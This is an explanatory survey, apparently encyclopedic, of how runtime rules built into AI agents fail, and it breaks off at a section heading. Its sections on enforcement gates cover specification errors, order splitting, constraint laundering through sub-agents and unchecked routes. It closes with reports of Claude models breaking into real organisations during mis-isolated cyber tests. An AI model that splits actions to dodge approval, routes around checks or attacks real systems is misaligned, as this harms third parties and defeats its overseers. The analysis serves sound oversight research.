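# Failures and unintended effects of governance built into AI agents

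## What governance-by-architecture is and why people want it

Governance-by-architecture means enforcing rules on AI agents through the software they run in. That software checks an agent's actions against a rule, then automatically stops, delays or records them. Companies can also try to control an agent by writing a policy document, training the underlying AI model to behave, giving it instructions in plain language, or disciplining the people responsible after something goes wrong. None of these methods guarantees what the agent will do at the moment it acts.

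The approach has failures of its own. Programmers can encode a different rule from the one their employer meant. An action can take a path that has no checks. People whose job is to approve risky actions can start approving everything. A small fault can disable much of the protection, and whoever operates the controls can gain power that others cannot easily remove. People bound by a rule may have no way to dispute it, and a control can do damage while working exactly as designed. Weighing these problems requires knowing how the controls work and what people hope to gain from them.

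### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include drones and robots, but it offers a useful test, which is whether the system selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. For example, an agent might look up suppliers, compare them and place the order, whereas a chatbot would only answer a question about them.

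The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text, so it cannot place an order by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, such as an amount and a supplier number. An ordinary program around the model, the runtime, reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit on steps. Some tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, take up to 18 tool calls in a row. In *From Craft to Kernel*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress the contrast between the model, whose proposals involve chance, and the runtime, which executes them mechanically.

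A tool call is only a request until the runtime carries it out, so software that the model does not control can examine it first. This is often easy because the call has named fields, and the software can read the amount, 62,000 euros, directly instead of interpreting prose. A check (some papers say "predicate") is a test that software runs on an action in this way. It allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person.

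### Locks and laws

People regulated conduct by building things long before AI agents existed. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), an article about the internet, describes four constraints on behaviour. Law orders people to do things and threatens punishment. Social norms also work by punishment, but a community imposes it instead of a state. Markets constrain through price. Architecture, in Lessig's sense, is the physical world as we find it, including distances and things people built, such as walls or a highway between two neighbourhoods. Online, software serves as the architecture.

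Law, social norms, markets and architecture can all constrain behavior, and more than one of them can impose the same constraint. *Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) gives the example of car radio theft. A legislature could raise the penalty to life in prison, or manufacturers could electronically lock each radio to one car so that it stops working if stolen. Either might end the thefts, but the lock may well be cheaper, and it avoids a barbaric sentence for a minor crime.

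For agents, the important features of architecture are when it acts and whom it depends on. Law and norms penalize people after they act, whereas a locked door stops a burglar before he gets in. Architecture also needs no one's cooperation. "Laws need police, prosecutors, and courts to have an effect; a lock does not," Lessig writes, and a lock works even on a thief who doesn't know it is there. Lessig also saw a drawback. In the original design of American nuclear missiles, crews in the silos had to decide whether to obey an order to launch. That made the system less reliable, but it also put a second human judgment between the order and the launch. Wiring every missile to one button would make the system more reliable but remove that judgment.

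Critics such as Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, have objected that software is a way of regulating in its own right and not a kind of architecture, though he too counts "impossible to ignore" among software's features.

The other three constraints are hard to apply to an AI agent. It has no liberty or savings to lose, so a legal threat has to work through the company behind it, and Blycha and colleagues complain that legal processes settle such matters slowly and after the fact, if at all. Shame does not affect an agent, and prices do so only if someone has made them part of its goal. A restriction built into the runtime works the same way whether the model has followed its instructions, misread them or picked up new ones from a malicious web page.

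### SARC and the purchasing agent

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework with the phrase governance-by-architecture in its subtitle, proposes that whoever deploys an agent should write down four things, whose initials form the name: the state (what information the agent can use), the action space (what it can do), the reward (what it is supposed to maximise) and the constraints. States, actions and rewards are standard terms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. Besanson adds a separate list of constraints, so that they hold even when breaking them would serve the goal.

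The worked example is an agent that buys things for a company. It can look up a supplier, create a purchase order and forward an order to a human approver. Orders of 50,000 euros or more need a manager's approval. Orders from first-time suppliers need a review by a separate team. A supplier counts as first-time if it has no record or if its first record is less than 90 days old.

Besanson sorts such rules into three classes. A hard rule allows no violations. The purchasing agent, for instance, may not order from a supplier that has failed identity checks or appears on a sanctions list. A soft rule allows violations but penalizes them. In the example, spending over any 24 hours should stay below 500,000 euros. From 475,000 euros on, the software slows the agent down with delays that grow with the overshoot, up to about two and a half minutes. Under an escalation rule, such as the approval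 and supplier-review rules, the runtime suspends an action until a person decides on it.

Each rule has to include its source (a statute, a contract or company policy), its class, the check itself, where the check runs, the response when the rule is triggered and a declared setting for how strict the check is. Besanson calls a rule missing even one of these entries merely "a comment". For hard rules, he wants the strictness setting to lean towards false positives (blocking harmless actions), because a looser setting produces more false negatives (letting harmful actions through).

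The checks run at enforcement points, which are fixed places in the cycle of planning and acting. SARC has four:

- The pre-action gate examines a tool call before the runtime executes it. Hard rules belong here wherever the call itself contains enough information to decide.
- The action-time monitor watches a tool while it runs and can interrupt it, for instance when costs pass a budget.
- The post-action auditor compares the situation before and after an action. It comes too late to prevent that action but can prevent the next one. Most soft rules sit here or in the monitor.
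- The escalation router receives whatever the other three flag for a human decision, passes it to the right person and returns the ruling.

Suppose the purchasing agent requests an order for 62,000 euros from a supplier that the company has used for years. The pre-action gate checks whether the agent is calling the tool that creates purchase orders and whether the amount is at least 50,000 euros. Both are true, so the runtime suspends the order and the router sends it to the purchasing managers. If a manager approves, the order goes ahead. If she changes the amount, the altered order has to pass the gate again. If she refuses, the agent has to plan something else. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the runtime treats the order as refused. Those ten minutes are the action's reversibility window, the time within which people can still decide on an action or undo it without increasing costs.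 For first-time suppliers, the window is four hours.

Besanson derives the approval rule from Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. A company has to choose the 50,000-euro figure and the ten-minute limit with its lawyers and the managers concerned, because Article 14 contains neither. The rest becomes mechanical only after that choice.

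### Where a rule can live

The same rule can be placed in any of four layers of the software, which Besanson ranks by how hard they are to avoid. The weakest is the prompt, the instructions that the model reads. A prompt might include the rule "Do not place orders of 50,000 euros or more without approval", but the model may ignore it, reinterpret it or get around it through a tool whose effects aren't visible on the screen.

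The next place for a rule is the orchestration code, the program that runs the agent's cycle. A line of code there can block a large order no matter what text the model produces, but it fails if the agent finds another route. For example, an agent that can also run general commands on a computer might reach the purchasing system without passing that line. Building the rule into the order tool blocks more of these routes, since the tool refuses the order no matter who calls it or how. The strongest place is outside the agent's process, in a network gateway or in the permissions of the account the agent uses, because a failure inside the agent's own program can't switch off a rule there.

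SARC therefore forbids putting a hard rule only in the prompt, since the company cannot rely on prompt instructions. Besanson still considers them useful because a model that takes the rules into account makes fewer requests that the gate has to reject, which saves computing time and the approvers' attention.

Much of this comes from the reference monitor, an old idea in computer security. A reference monitor is a component that stands between programs and the resources they use. The system must invoke it on every access, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it is correct. Besanson adapts these three conditions to agents. Every action has to pass at least one enforcement point, hard rules have to live outside the prompt, and it must be possible to compare the log mechanically with the written rules. The last condition is looser than the original,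 because a log that agrees with the rules is good evidence that the checks ran but doesn't prove that their code is free of errors.

Other proposals from 2026 share the design. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* places an outside check at seven points in the agent's cycle. In Wen and colleagues' proposal, the model can only propose actions, and a rule-based core program decides on them.

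### The case for building rules in

One reason people want governance built into an agent's architecture is speed. Joshi and Shukla, in *Governance- and Security-by-Design*, point out that an agent in financial trading or medical diagnosis may make thousands of decisions a minute. Human reviewers cannot read them all, so they check a sample or look back later, and the harm may be done by the time they see a pattern. Joshi and Shukla's remedy differs from SARC because their monitors are themselves AI agents. Besanson rejects checks that ask another language model, because they slow every step and bring back the unpredictability they were supposed to contain. Comparing an amount with a threshold has neither problem.

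People also want governance built into the architecture because lighter safeguards do badly when someone tries to mislead the agent. Wen and colleagues tested two agent frameworks, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent processed. The frameworks' own safeguards stopped fewer than 9 per cent of the unsafe operations. With the rule-based core in place, the figure was 76 to 95 per cent. The size of the gap may not carry over, because the researchers were testing their own product and the built-in safeguards were tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all long superseded. The ranking is less likely to change, since a text filter covers what the model writes but often not what a tool then does.

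Companies also want the records. SARC automatically records each action in a trace, along with the checks that ran on it, their results, and the chain of people and agents who authorized it. Besanson wrote a program that checks that, in a given trace, every applicable rule was tested at a suitable point and with the declared response, and that the chain of authority is complete. The checking work grows only with the number of actions times the number of rules, and an auditor can do it without access to the model or its prompts. Ordinarily, staff have to reconstruct this information afterwards from logs kept for other purposes.

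#### Why a large penalty is not enough

An obvious alternative is to leave the rule inside the agent's goal and subtract a large number from its reward whenever it breaks the rule. Besanson has a short proof that this cannot work in general. An agent has to choose between a safe action, which earns nothing, and a risky one. With probability ε the risky action breaks the rule and costs a penalty M. Otherwise it earns a gain G. Its expected value is

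(1 − ε)G − εM

and an agent that maximises expected reward will take the risk whenever this is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is

ε < G / (G + M)

For any finite M, the right-hand side is greater than zero, so the risk is worth taking whenever the chance of violation is small enough.

If an agent gains 10 when a risky action complies with a rule and loses 1,000 when it breaks the rule, the agent will take the action whenever the chance of a violation is below 10/1,010, or just under 1 per cent. At a 0.5 per cent chance, the action is worth 9.95 − 5 = 4.95 on average, so the agent will choose it every time. Over 1,000 such choices, about five violations can be expected. Raising the penalty to 10,000 only lowers the threshold to about 0.1 per cent. A hard rule excludes any action with a chance of violation above zero, whatever the gain.

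Besanson notes that the proof shows only that such cases exist, not that penalties always fail. If a designer knew that the chance of violation was never below 0.5 per cent, they could set the penalty at 2,000 and the agent would choose the safe action. But designers seldom know this, especially about rare events. The hard rule also has a drawback, because it gives up the gain in the 99.5 per cent of cases where nothing would have gone wrong. The proof concerns an agent that strictly maximises expected reward, but Besanson grants that in many agents built on language models the "reward" is only a business objective or a way of ranking options. For those agents, the proof describes an incentive built into the goal and does not predict how a given model will behave.

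#### The simulated test

Besanson then tried the framework on a simulation of the purchasing agent. Each run had 1,000 orders, with a median of about 4,900 euros and a few very large ones, and 13.5 per cent of the orders went to first-time suppliers. Besanson deliberately rewarded the simulated agent for the total amount it spent, to create pressure against the rules. The approval rule for large orders was an escalation rule in the worked example but is a hard rule in the simulation.

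He compared SARC with four common practices over 50 runs each: an audit after the fact, a filter on the agent's text output, a rule for large orders in the orchestration code, and a general-purpose policy engine that handles large orders and first-time suppliers but has no response to overspending. The figures are averages per run.

| Method | Forbidden large orders executed | Breaches of the soft spending limit | First-time suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person | Added delay per step |
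|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the fact | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 | 0 ms |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 | 7 ms |
| Orchestration rule | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 | 12 ms |
| Policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 | 15 ms |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 | 21 ms |

The audit let through 26.8 forbidden orders, while SARC let through none. Both numbers follow almost directly from the set-up. Given the spread of order sizes, about 27 in 1,000 should exceed 50,000 euros, so the audit let through practically all of them because it begins only after the purchase. SARC's result depends on checks that never err and always run. Besanson acknowledges this, and when he added faulty checks to the simulation, some forbidden orders got through.

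SARC was not alone in reaching zero, because a single line in the orchestration code did too. SARC's advantage in the table is that it covers all three rules at once. The drop in spending breaches, from about 937 to 99, comes from slowing later orders alone, and Besanson expects that a policy engine with the same response would do about as well. The test supports a modest claim about timing, that a check can prevent an action only if it runs beforehand.

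The table also shows the added delay and staff time. The delay of 21 milliseconds hardly matters when a model may take tens of seconds per step, although the simulation's delays are assumed, not measured. The 160 cases sent to people matter more. At the simulation's assumed six minutes per case, they take 16 hours of staff time for every 1,000 orders. Besanson treats staffing as a main cost of the approach and uses a queueing model to estimate it.

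The test used an artificial task, and he does not expect its numbers to hold in real purchasing, let alone in hospitals or customer service. It also included no attacks on the simulated agent. He leaves it to later work to test SARC against hidden malicious instructions, connect it to existing agent software, and run a trial beside a real purchasing agent. He does not claim that SARC makes a system safe or lawful, because it can enforce and record only the rules that someone has written into it. If those rules rest on a mistaken reading of the law, a company's software can keep perfect records and still be, in his phrase, "auditable but not compliant".

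## When the coded rule is not the rule that was meant

A specification error occurs when a check runs exactly as written, but the rule its programmer wrote is not the one the company or the law meant. For example, a gate might allow a large order because someone typed the limit as 500,000 where the policy says 50,000. If the agent instead places the order through a tool that no gate covers, that is a bypass, because the action takes effect without the check having run. Closing the extra route fixes a bypass, but it does not correct a check whose rule is wrong.

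Specification errors are hard to find because the record agrees with the coded rule even when the rule is wrong. In his simulation of the purchasing agent, Besanson made the check miss 10 per cent of forbidden orders, and about 2.5 forbidden orders got through per 1,000 orders. He could count them because the simulation defined a forbidden order as one above 50,000 euros. The count would have been the same if 50,000 euros had been the wrong limit, or if the rule should have measured something other than the size of a single order.

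### From Article 14 to a line of code

Besanson divides the path from a law to a check into four stages: the article of the statute, the duty it creates for a particular company, the constraint in the specification, and the check that runs. His worked example starts from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the source of the purchasing agent's approval rule. The article imposes a general duty of effective oversight and also requires that the person overseeing the system be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

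For the purchasing agent, he turns this first into a duty to hold large orders for a manager, then into a check by the gate on the tool and the amount.

The coded check leaves out much of the article. It replaces "any particular situation" with any single large order, so a strange order for 40,000 euros from a supplier in a dispute with the company is too small to reach a manager. The article also covers reversing an output, but the check only lets a manager refuse an order beforehand. Anyone who wants to cancel the order a day later must use some other means.

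Besanson says that lawyers contest the move from statute to duty, and he describes each later step as mechanical once the one before it is settled. But his own example contains an error at one of the mechanical steps. The duty covers orders "above" the threshold, while the code catches orders of 50,000 euros or more, so they treat an order for exactly 50,000 differently. That error is tiny and errs on the safe side. A more serious one could come from the field named "amount", which the specification describes only as a sum in euros. An order for 45,000 euros before sales tax comes to 54,000 with tax at 20 per cent. Whether a manager sees it depends on a convention that the accounts department knows and the programmer may not. Grimmelmann (2023) argues more generally that the meaning of software also depends on a community's conventions, so even finished code needs interpreting.

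Almada (2023) writes in *Regulating Machine Learning by Design* that designers who respond to a legal requirement with a technical decision "hardcode an interpretation" of it. He thinks this works best when people accept the requirement as legitimate and programmers can express it as if–then statements and change it later. Otherwise, designers may pursue a legal goal only as far as it fits into code. He still counts Article 14 among the good candidates, because there is wide demand for tools that let people control high-risk AI. That seems right for requiring an approval screen to exist, but less convincing for deciding which actions should appear on it. In the purchasing example, that decision needed a number that the law doesn't supply.

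Article 14 may not even cover the purchasing agent. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples that include software for scoring exams, sorting CVs and scoring credit. Buying supplies is not among them, nor is it in Besanson's own table of the law's high-risk areas. If the article doesn't apply, a company may still want the approval rule, but it would be recording a statute that doesn't require the rule as its source. SARC's audit program would not detect this, because it compares the trace with the specification but never the specification with the statute.

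A legal rule may have gaps before anyone turns it into code. According to *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), the AI Act does not define agentic AI and regulates systems by a fixed "intended purpose". An office agent that orders paper one day and sorts job applications the next fits that scheme badly. The paper also calls all of an agent's intermediate steps inherently unforeseeable for its developer. This is too strong, since developers choose an agent's tools, as the same paper stresses when it criticises guidance from the UK's data protection regulator.

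Article 14 is not yet enforceable for high-risk systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and delayed it, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators fixed these dates and did not tie them to the publication of technical standards. Those standards will describe how providers can comply, and following them will create a legal presumption of conformity, but they were not yet available when Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) appeared in July. A company that codes Article 14 before the standards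 are published is guessing at details that they may settle differently.

### Two orders of 30,000 euros

Suppose the company rewards its purchasing agent for completed purchases. SARC's sample specification comes close to this, with a weight of 0.6 on the volume of work done and 0.4 on speed. The company needs 60,000 euros' worth of machine parts from one supplier, and a single order would have to wait for a manager. The agent instead places two orders of 30,000 euros each. Both pass the gate because each is below 50,000 euros. No manager sees either order, and the trace shows two purchases that followed the rules.

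The agent may split an order without intending to defeat the rule. If its prompt mentions that large orders wait for approval, as Besanson recommends to avoid blocked requests, the prompt and the goal together favour splitting. Or the agent may split the order because the parts are going to two warehouses. The check's result is the same in both cases. A written policy could forbid splitting an order to avoid approval, and a manager applying it would ask why there were two orders.

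Two other safeguards in the sample specification would also miss this. The 24-hour spending limit, its only running total, doesn't distinguish between suppliers and only slows the agent down. The specification also pairs the goal with an integrity test, which checks whether a higher volume of work still correlates with passing audits. Split orders pass their audits, so an agent that split more and more of them would appear to be doing well.

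An obvious repair is to add up all orders to one supplier over, say, seven days and send a manager any order that brings the total to 50,000 euros or more. The second order for machine parts would then go to a manager. But the first order has already gone out by then, so a manager who refuses the second leaves the company with half its parts.

The new check also catches unrelated orders. On Monday, marketing orders brochures for 28,000 euros from a large office supplier. On Tuesday, facilities orders chairs for 26,000 euros from the same firm. The total is 54,000 euros, so the software holds the chair order. If a manager approves it, the software also holds Wednesday's 500-euro order for printer paper, because the total is already over the limit. Shortening the period to one day would let these orders through, but it would also let through any purchase split into two orders a day apart. Requiring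 a project code on each order would separate the brochures from the chairs, but the agent fills in the code, so it could still split a purchase by giving each part a different code.

Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on the costs the company assigns to its mistakes. In an illustration by Besanson, sending a case to a person costs 5 units and missing a violation costs 100. With those costs, the supplier total is worth using as long as it sends managers fewer than 20 needless cases for each split it catches. Managers can count the needless cases, but splits are harder to count because the existing check has recorded each one as two ordinary orders.

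### Rules about the path

Some violations exist only in a sequence of actions. An agent that reads a confidential database has done nothing wrong, and neither has one that emails a customer, but an agent that does the first and then the second may have leaked data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore propose that each rule should be a function of four things:

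π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, which is every step the agent has taken so far in the task, with inputs and outputs. s* is the proposed next step, which the software examines before the step runs. Σ is the shared state, a record of facts about the organisation that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have opened which restricted files. The function returns the probability that the step would violate the rule. It has to be deterministic, so that an auditor who feeds in the recorded inputs gets the same result. An ordinary list of permissions is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action and returns 0 or 1.

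Their rule against leaks shows how a graded score works. For any step that sends data outside the organisation, it returns the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched so far, divided by the top of the scale. An agent that has opened a level 3 file on a scale of 5 scores 0.6 when it tries to send an outside email. As long as it sends nothing, it scores 0. A central program then combines the scores of all the rules:

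v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, the program allows the step, pauses it (for instance, to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task. The organisation chooses the cut-off points.

For the machine parts, such a rule would add up the orders to one supplier on the current path. The second order would bring the sum to 60,000 euros, and the score would jump. The brochures and the chairs belong to separate tasks, so the rule would not add them together. This clearly improves on the supplier total, because the path contains information about which orders belong together. SARC could use the same kind of rule, since its checks can already read past spending. Besanson regards the two proposals as complementary.

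The improvement applies only within a single task. If the agent places the second order in a new task, or a different agent places it, the first order is no longer on the path. The rule then has to use the shared state, which lists the machine parts along with the brochures and chairs, and somebody again has to decide which orders count as one purchase. In Kyvvu, the commercial product that Kaptein and colleagues describe as their reference implementation, the shared records of agents working at the same time agree only after a delay. Two agents that order at the same moment could each see a total that leaves out the other's order.

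Someone also has to write the function. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates, in which compliance staff choose, for example, which actions need prior approval and at what level of risk. They say this takes "governance judgment but not programming". Compliance staff are better placed to make the decision, but it is the same decision that produced the figure of 50,000 euros.

Kyvvu's scores express how serious a concern is and can't yet be usefully read as probabilities. Converting them would take a large number of recorded paths that people have labelled as violations or not, and Kaptein and colleagues say that too few exist. The formula for combining scores also causes a problem. Ten rules that each return 0.1 combine to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the software may block a step that no single rule would have blocked, as Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. Moreover, the combined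 score v is the probability of at least one violation only if the rules' violations are independent. Two rules that both react to the same pair of split orders, each with a score of 0.5, combine to 0.75 although there is only one suspicion. SARC avoids such double counting for overlapping soft rules by taking the larger cost.

The proposal comes with no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu. It argues soundly that a rule about a sequence needs a check that examines the sequence. Nobody has measured how many split orders such a check would catch or how many chair orders it would delay. The proposal also assumes that agents do not plan their way around the scores. Kaptein and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile, since an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to combine low-scoring steps into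 a forbidden result.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers knew the problem behind the split order long before AI agents existed. They distinguish rules, which fix the outcome of cases in advance, from standards, which leave room for judgment. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. "Orders of 50,000 euros or more need approval" is a rule. Under a standard such as "ask before making a significant commitment", hardly anyone would treat the two orders for machine parts as separate.

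Grimmelmann argued in *Regulation by Software* that software always applies rules. A programmer settles the response to every possible input before any case arises, and no one has to judge how the facts fit the rule. A party in court can raise circumstances that the rule's author never considered, but a program can use only the facts its programmer thought relevant. If she changes her mind after seeing a case, she can change the result only for later cases. The fact that one machine needs both deliveries of parts is relevant to the approval rule, but the order form has no field for it.

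He still thought software could regulate well in some settings. Rules are attractive where people value consistency, and he expected software to do well in online marketplaces, whose rules are simple and well understood. A ban on buying from sanctioned suppliers is similarly simple. Standards work better than rules where people lack the information to write good ones, and a company in its first months of using a purchasing agent usually lacks that information.

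Laurence Diver, a legal scholar, calls the extreme form of this rule-following computational legalism. The abstract of his article, reprinted in barnoldlaw's blog post *Digisprudence* (2020), lists six features of it, which are code's "ruleishness", opacity, immediacy, immutability, pervasiveness and private production. COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism*, also by Diver, describes code as often "simultaneously more powerful and less adaptable" than a legal system, which works through delay, flexible interpretation and later remedies. A wrong rule in code therefore applies strictly and at once, with no judge to soften it. Immutability is less of a concern for agents, because a company can edit its own gate, whereas Diver studied blockchain applications, whose code is hard to change by design. Pasquale is more pessimistic in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*. He writes that attempts to replace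 all standards with rules have failed, and he expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail too.

The premise that software can apply only rules is weaker than it was in 2005, because a language model can now read two purchase requests and give an opinion on whether they are really one purchase. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, an essay on law in general, argues that growing computing power favours standards, because better search and prediction make their application less uncertain. For agents, a check that applies a standard is less predictable than one that applies a rule. SARC objects to asking another model, and Kaptein and colleagues require that the same inputs always give the same result. However, Kaptein and colleagues would treat a model's verdict as one more step on the agent's path, which a deterministic rule can then take into account.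 A model could flag pairs of orders that look like a single purchase, and a fixed rule could send every flagged pair to a manager. The model would still make mistakes, and hidden instructions in a supplier's document might mislead it, but it could use facts for which the order form has no field.

### Checks that go stale

A check that was correct when written can become wrong as the interpretation of the law changes. Besanson gives the example of a constraint based on a 2024 reading of Article 14, which later court decisions may make outdated. The software would keep applying the old reading, and its audit program would certify compliance with it because every action passed the declared checks. A company may even use the clean record to deflect blame.

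Legal details can change quickly. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues correctly gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, but the July amendment postponed them. A gate that relied on the August date would now label something a legal duty before the law requires it. Almada lists the difficulty of changing hardcoded rules among the standard criticisms of regulation through design, and suggests that the law could require software to be modular and easy to maintain.

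Defenders of coded rules can reply that written rules have the same weaknesses. Human buyers can split orders too, and an office manual can go out of date without anyone noticing. Code at least lets people find out which version of a rule is in use. Besanson wants every check and threshold to have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a history of changes, with lawyers, compliance staff, subject experts and engineers all signing off. Kaptein and colleagues would record the version in force at each step, so that reviewers can judge a decision by the rules that applied at the time. They also recommend running a new rule in flag-only mode first. The software logs what it would have done under the rule without acting on it, and staff compare the log with a representative sample of real tasks.

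That kind of trial would help with the running total per supplier. After a month, the log would list every order that the check would have held. A purchasing manager could separate the splits from needless holds like the chairs, and see whether there were more or fewer than 20 needless holds for each split. A memo about order splitting can't be tested this way. But the trial would show only the orders that the new check flags, so it would miss a split in which the agent bought half the parts from a second supplier. Changes to a rule also reach all agents immediately, including mistaken corrections.

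Besanson claims that systems under SARC fail as violations of declared constraints, which people can correct, rather than as unobservable anomalies. Specification errors don't fit this claim, since the two orders for machine parts violated no declared constraint. The trace contains both orders, with the tool calls and amounts, so a person can quickly check for a split, but only if they already suspect one. SARC assumes that staff will keep the checks in line with the law and the company's intentions, but Besanson does not prescribe how, and he warns that a constraint nobody owns will decay wherever it sits in the software.

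## Actions that never meet a check

A correctly written check can't stop an action that never reaches it, a problem called bypass. The purchasing agent's order for 62,000 euros waits for a manager's approval only if it goes through the check. If the agent can also send email, and a supplier accepts an emailed request as an order, the company can end up owing 62,000 euros without any manager having been asked.

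Programmers may have left a route uncovered, as with the email. People may rely on a boundary that isn't there. Users may switch a control off because it slows them down, or take the work to a tool that the control doesn't reach. (A check that crashes and lets everything through has a similar effect, but the cause is a fault in the check and not a gap around it.)

A bypass usually leaves less evidence than a specification error. The trace showed the two split orders for machine parts, but it doesn't record the emailed order as a purchase, so SARC's audit program has nothing to test and reports no discrepancy. To find that order, someone has to compare the trace with a record made outside the agent's software, such as the supplier's invoices.

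### Routes nobody covered

SARC requires every action to pass at least one enforcement point, to prevent unchecked routes. Besanson treats this requirement as a property of the software's structure, which people verify by inspecting each path from the agent to a tool. A path that bypasses the enforcement points violates the requirement even if no forbidden action has ever taken it, so a company can find the gap before it leads to an accident.

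Inspecting an agent's tools for unchecked actions is quick if the agent has only three purchasing tools. It takes much longer if the agent has a web browser or can run general commands, because one such tool gives access to everything the computer can reach. The list of tools also changes, so an inspection done in March doesn't cover a tool that someone connects in April.

A forbidden action can also escape a check when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the purchasing agent may not buy from sanctioned suppliers, but it can pass jobs to a facilities agent that has its own ordering tool and no such rule. The purchasing agent's gate checks only the request to the facilities agent, which is harmless in itself, and the facilities agent then places the forbidden order. Besanson calls this constraint laundering. His remedy is inheritance, in which the second agent takes on every rule of the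 first that it has enough information to test, and the first agent's software tests the remaining hard and escalation rules before handing the job over. The stricter permissions also apply. If the purchasing agent may spend 50,000 euros and the facilities agent 200,000, a job passed from one to the other has a limit of 50,000.

This works only if the ordering tool applies the reduced limit. If the tool instead looks up the facilities agent's own login, it will allow 200,000, whatever limit came with the request. The remedy therefore depends on software that somebody else may have written.

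The same dependence affects more ambitious designs. In Tallam's five-plane architecture, a reasoning plane decides whether an agent may take an action. Four existing kinds of system then carry out the decision: those that control the network, identities, the computers that run the software, and the data. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. Besides allowing or blocking an action, it can, for example, narrow the agent's permissions or undo a step. An action goes ahead only if every plane involved confirms that it has done its part.

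The reasoning plane can evaluate a plan before any tool call only if the agent's own software sends it the plan. Each of the seven points needs a hook, a place where an outside program can inspect what the agent is doing and intervene. A company that builds its own agent can add these hooks, but one that buys a finished agent gets only the hooks the vendor chose to provide, and an outside design can't force the vendor to add more. Without these hooks, network controls can still stop traffic to an unknown address, but they would evaluate a single message without the plan that explains it, which the reasoning plane was meant to examine.

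How much unchecked actions matter in practice is unknown. Tallam argues from the structure of the design that the seven points cover the agent's cycle, but does not prove it formally. The working code implements the core of the decision engine, which reaches a verdict in millionths of a second, measured only on actions that have already reached the engine. Tallam leaves a test of the whole system with live agents for later.

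### A boundary that was not there

Isolation can replace many checks. If an agent's computer has no connection to the outside world, nobody needs to judge what the agent sends out. Events in 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show what happens when an agent is supposed to be isolated but isn't.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In a common exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret text from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises whose prompts told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the exercises, the machines were online without either of them knowing.

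The models went on to break into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model got into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

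The tests relied on the false assumption that no outgoing connection existed, with almost no other safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense". The sentence in the prompt did not add a second layer, because it described the environment but contained no prohibition. It may even have done harm by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to instruct the models not to use the internet, and to verify before every test that the environment is sealed.

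Anthropic began looking for incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a batch of transcripts. In August, that batch turned out to contain a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had a record of it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as severe.

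The extent to which the open connection was to blame is disputed, and Anthropic has changed its own position. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were biased towards treating the internet as simulated and were reckless in pursuing their task. When it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both conclusions can be true, because missing isolation makes harm possible and the agent's conduct then determines how much occurs.

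These conditions were unusual because the prompts told the models to attack something and Anthropic had deliberately removed the safeguards that its released models have. But unintended actions also occur in less extreme settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases on real websites, all with minimal impact. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company took over two months to discover one of them.

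### Controls that users switch off or leave behind

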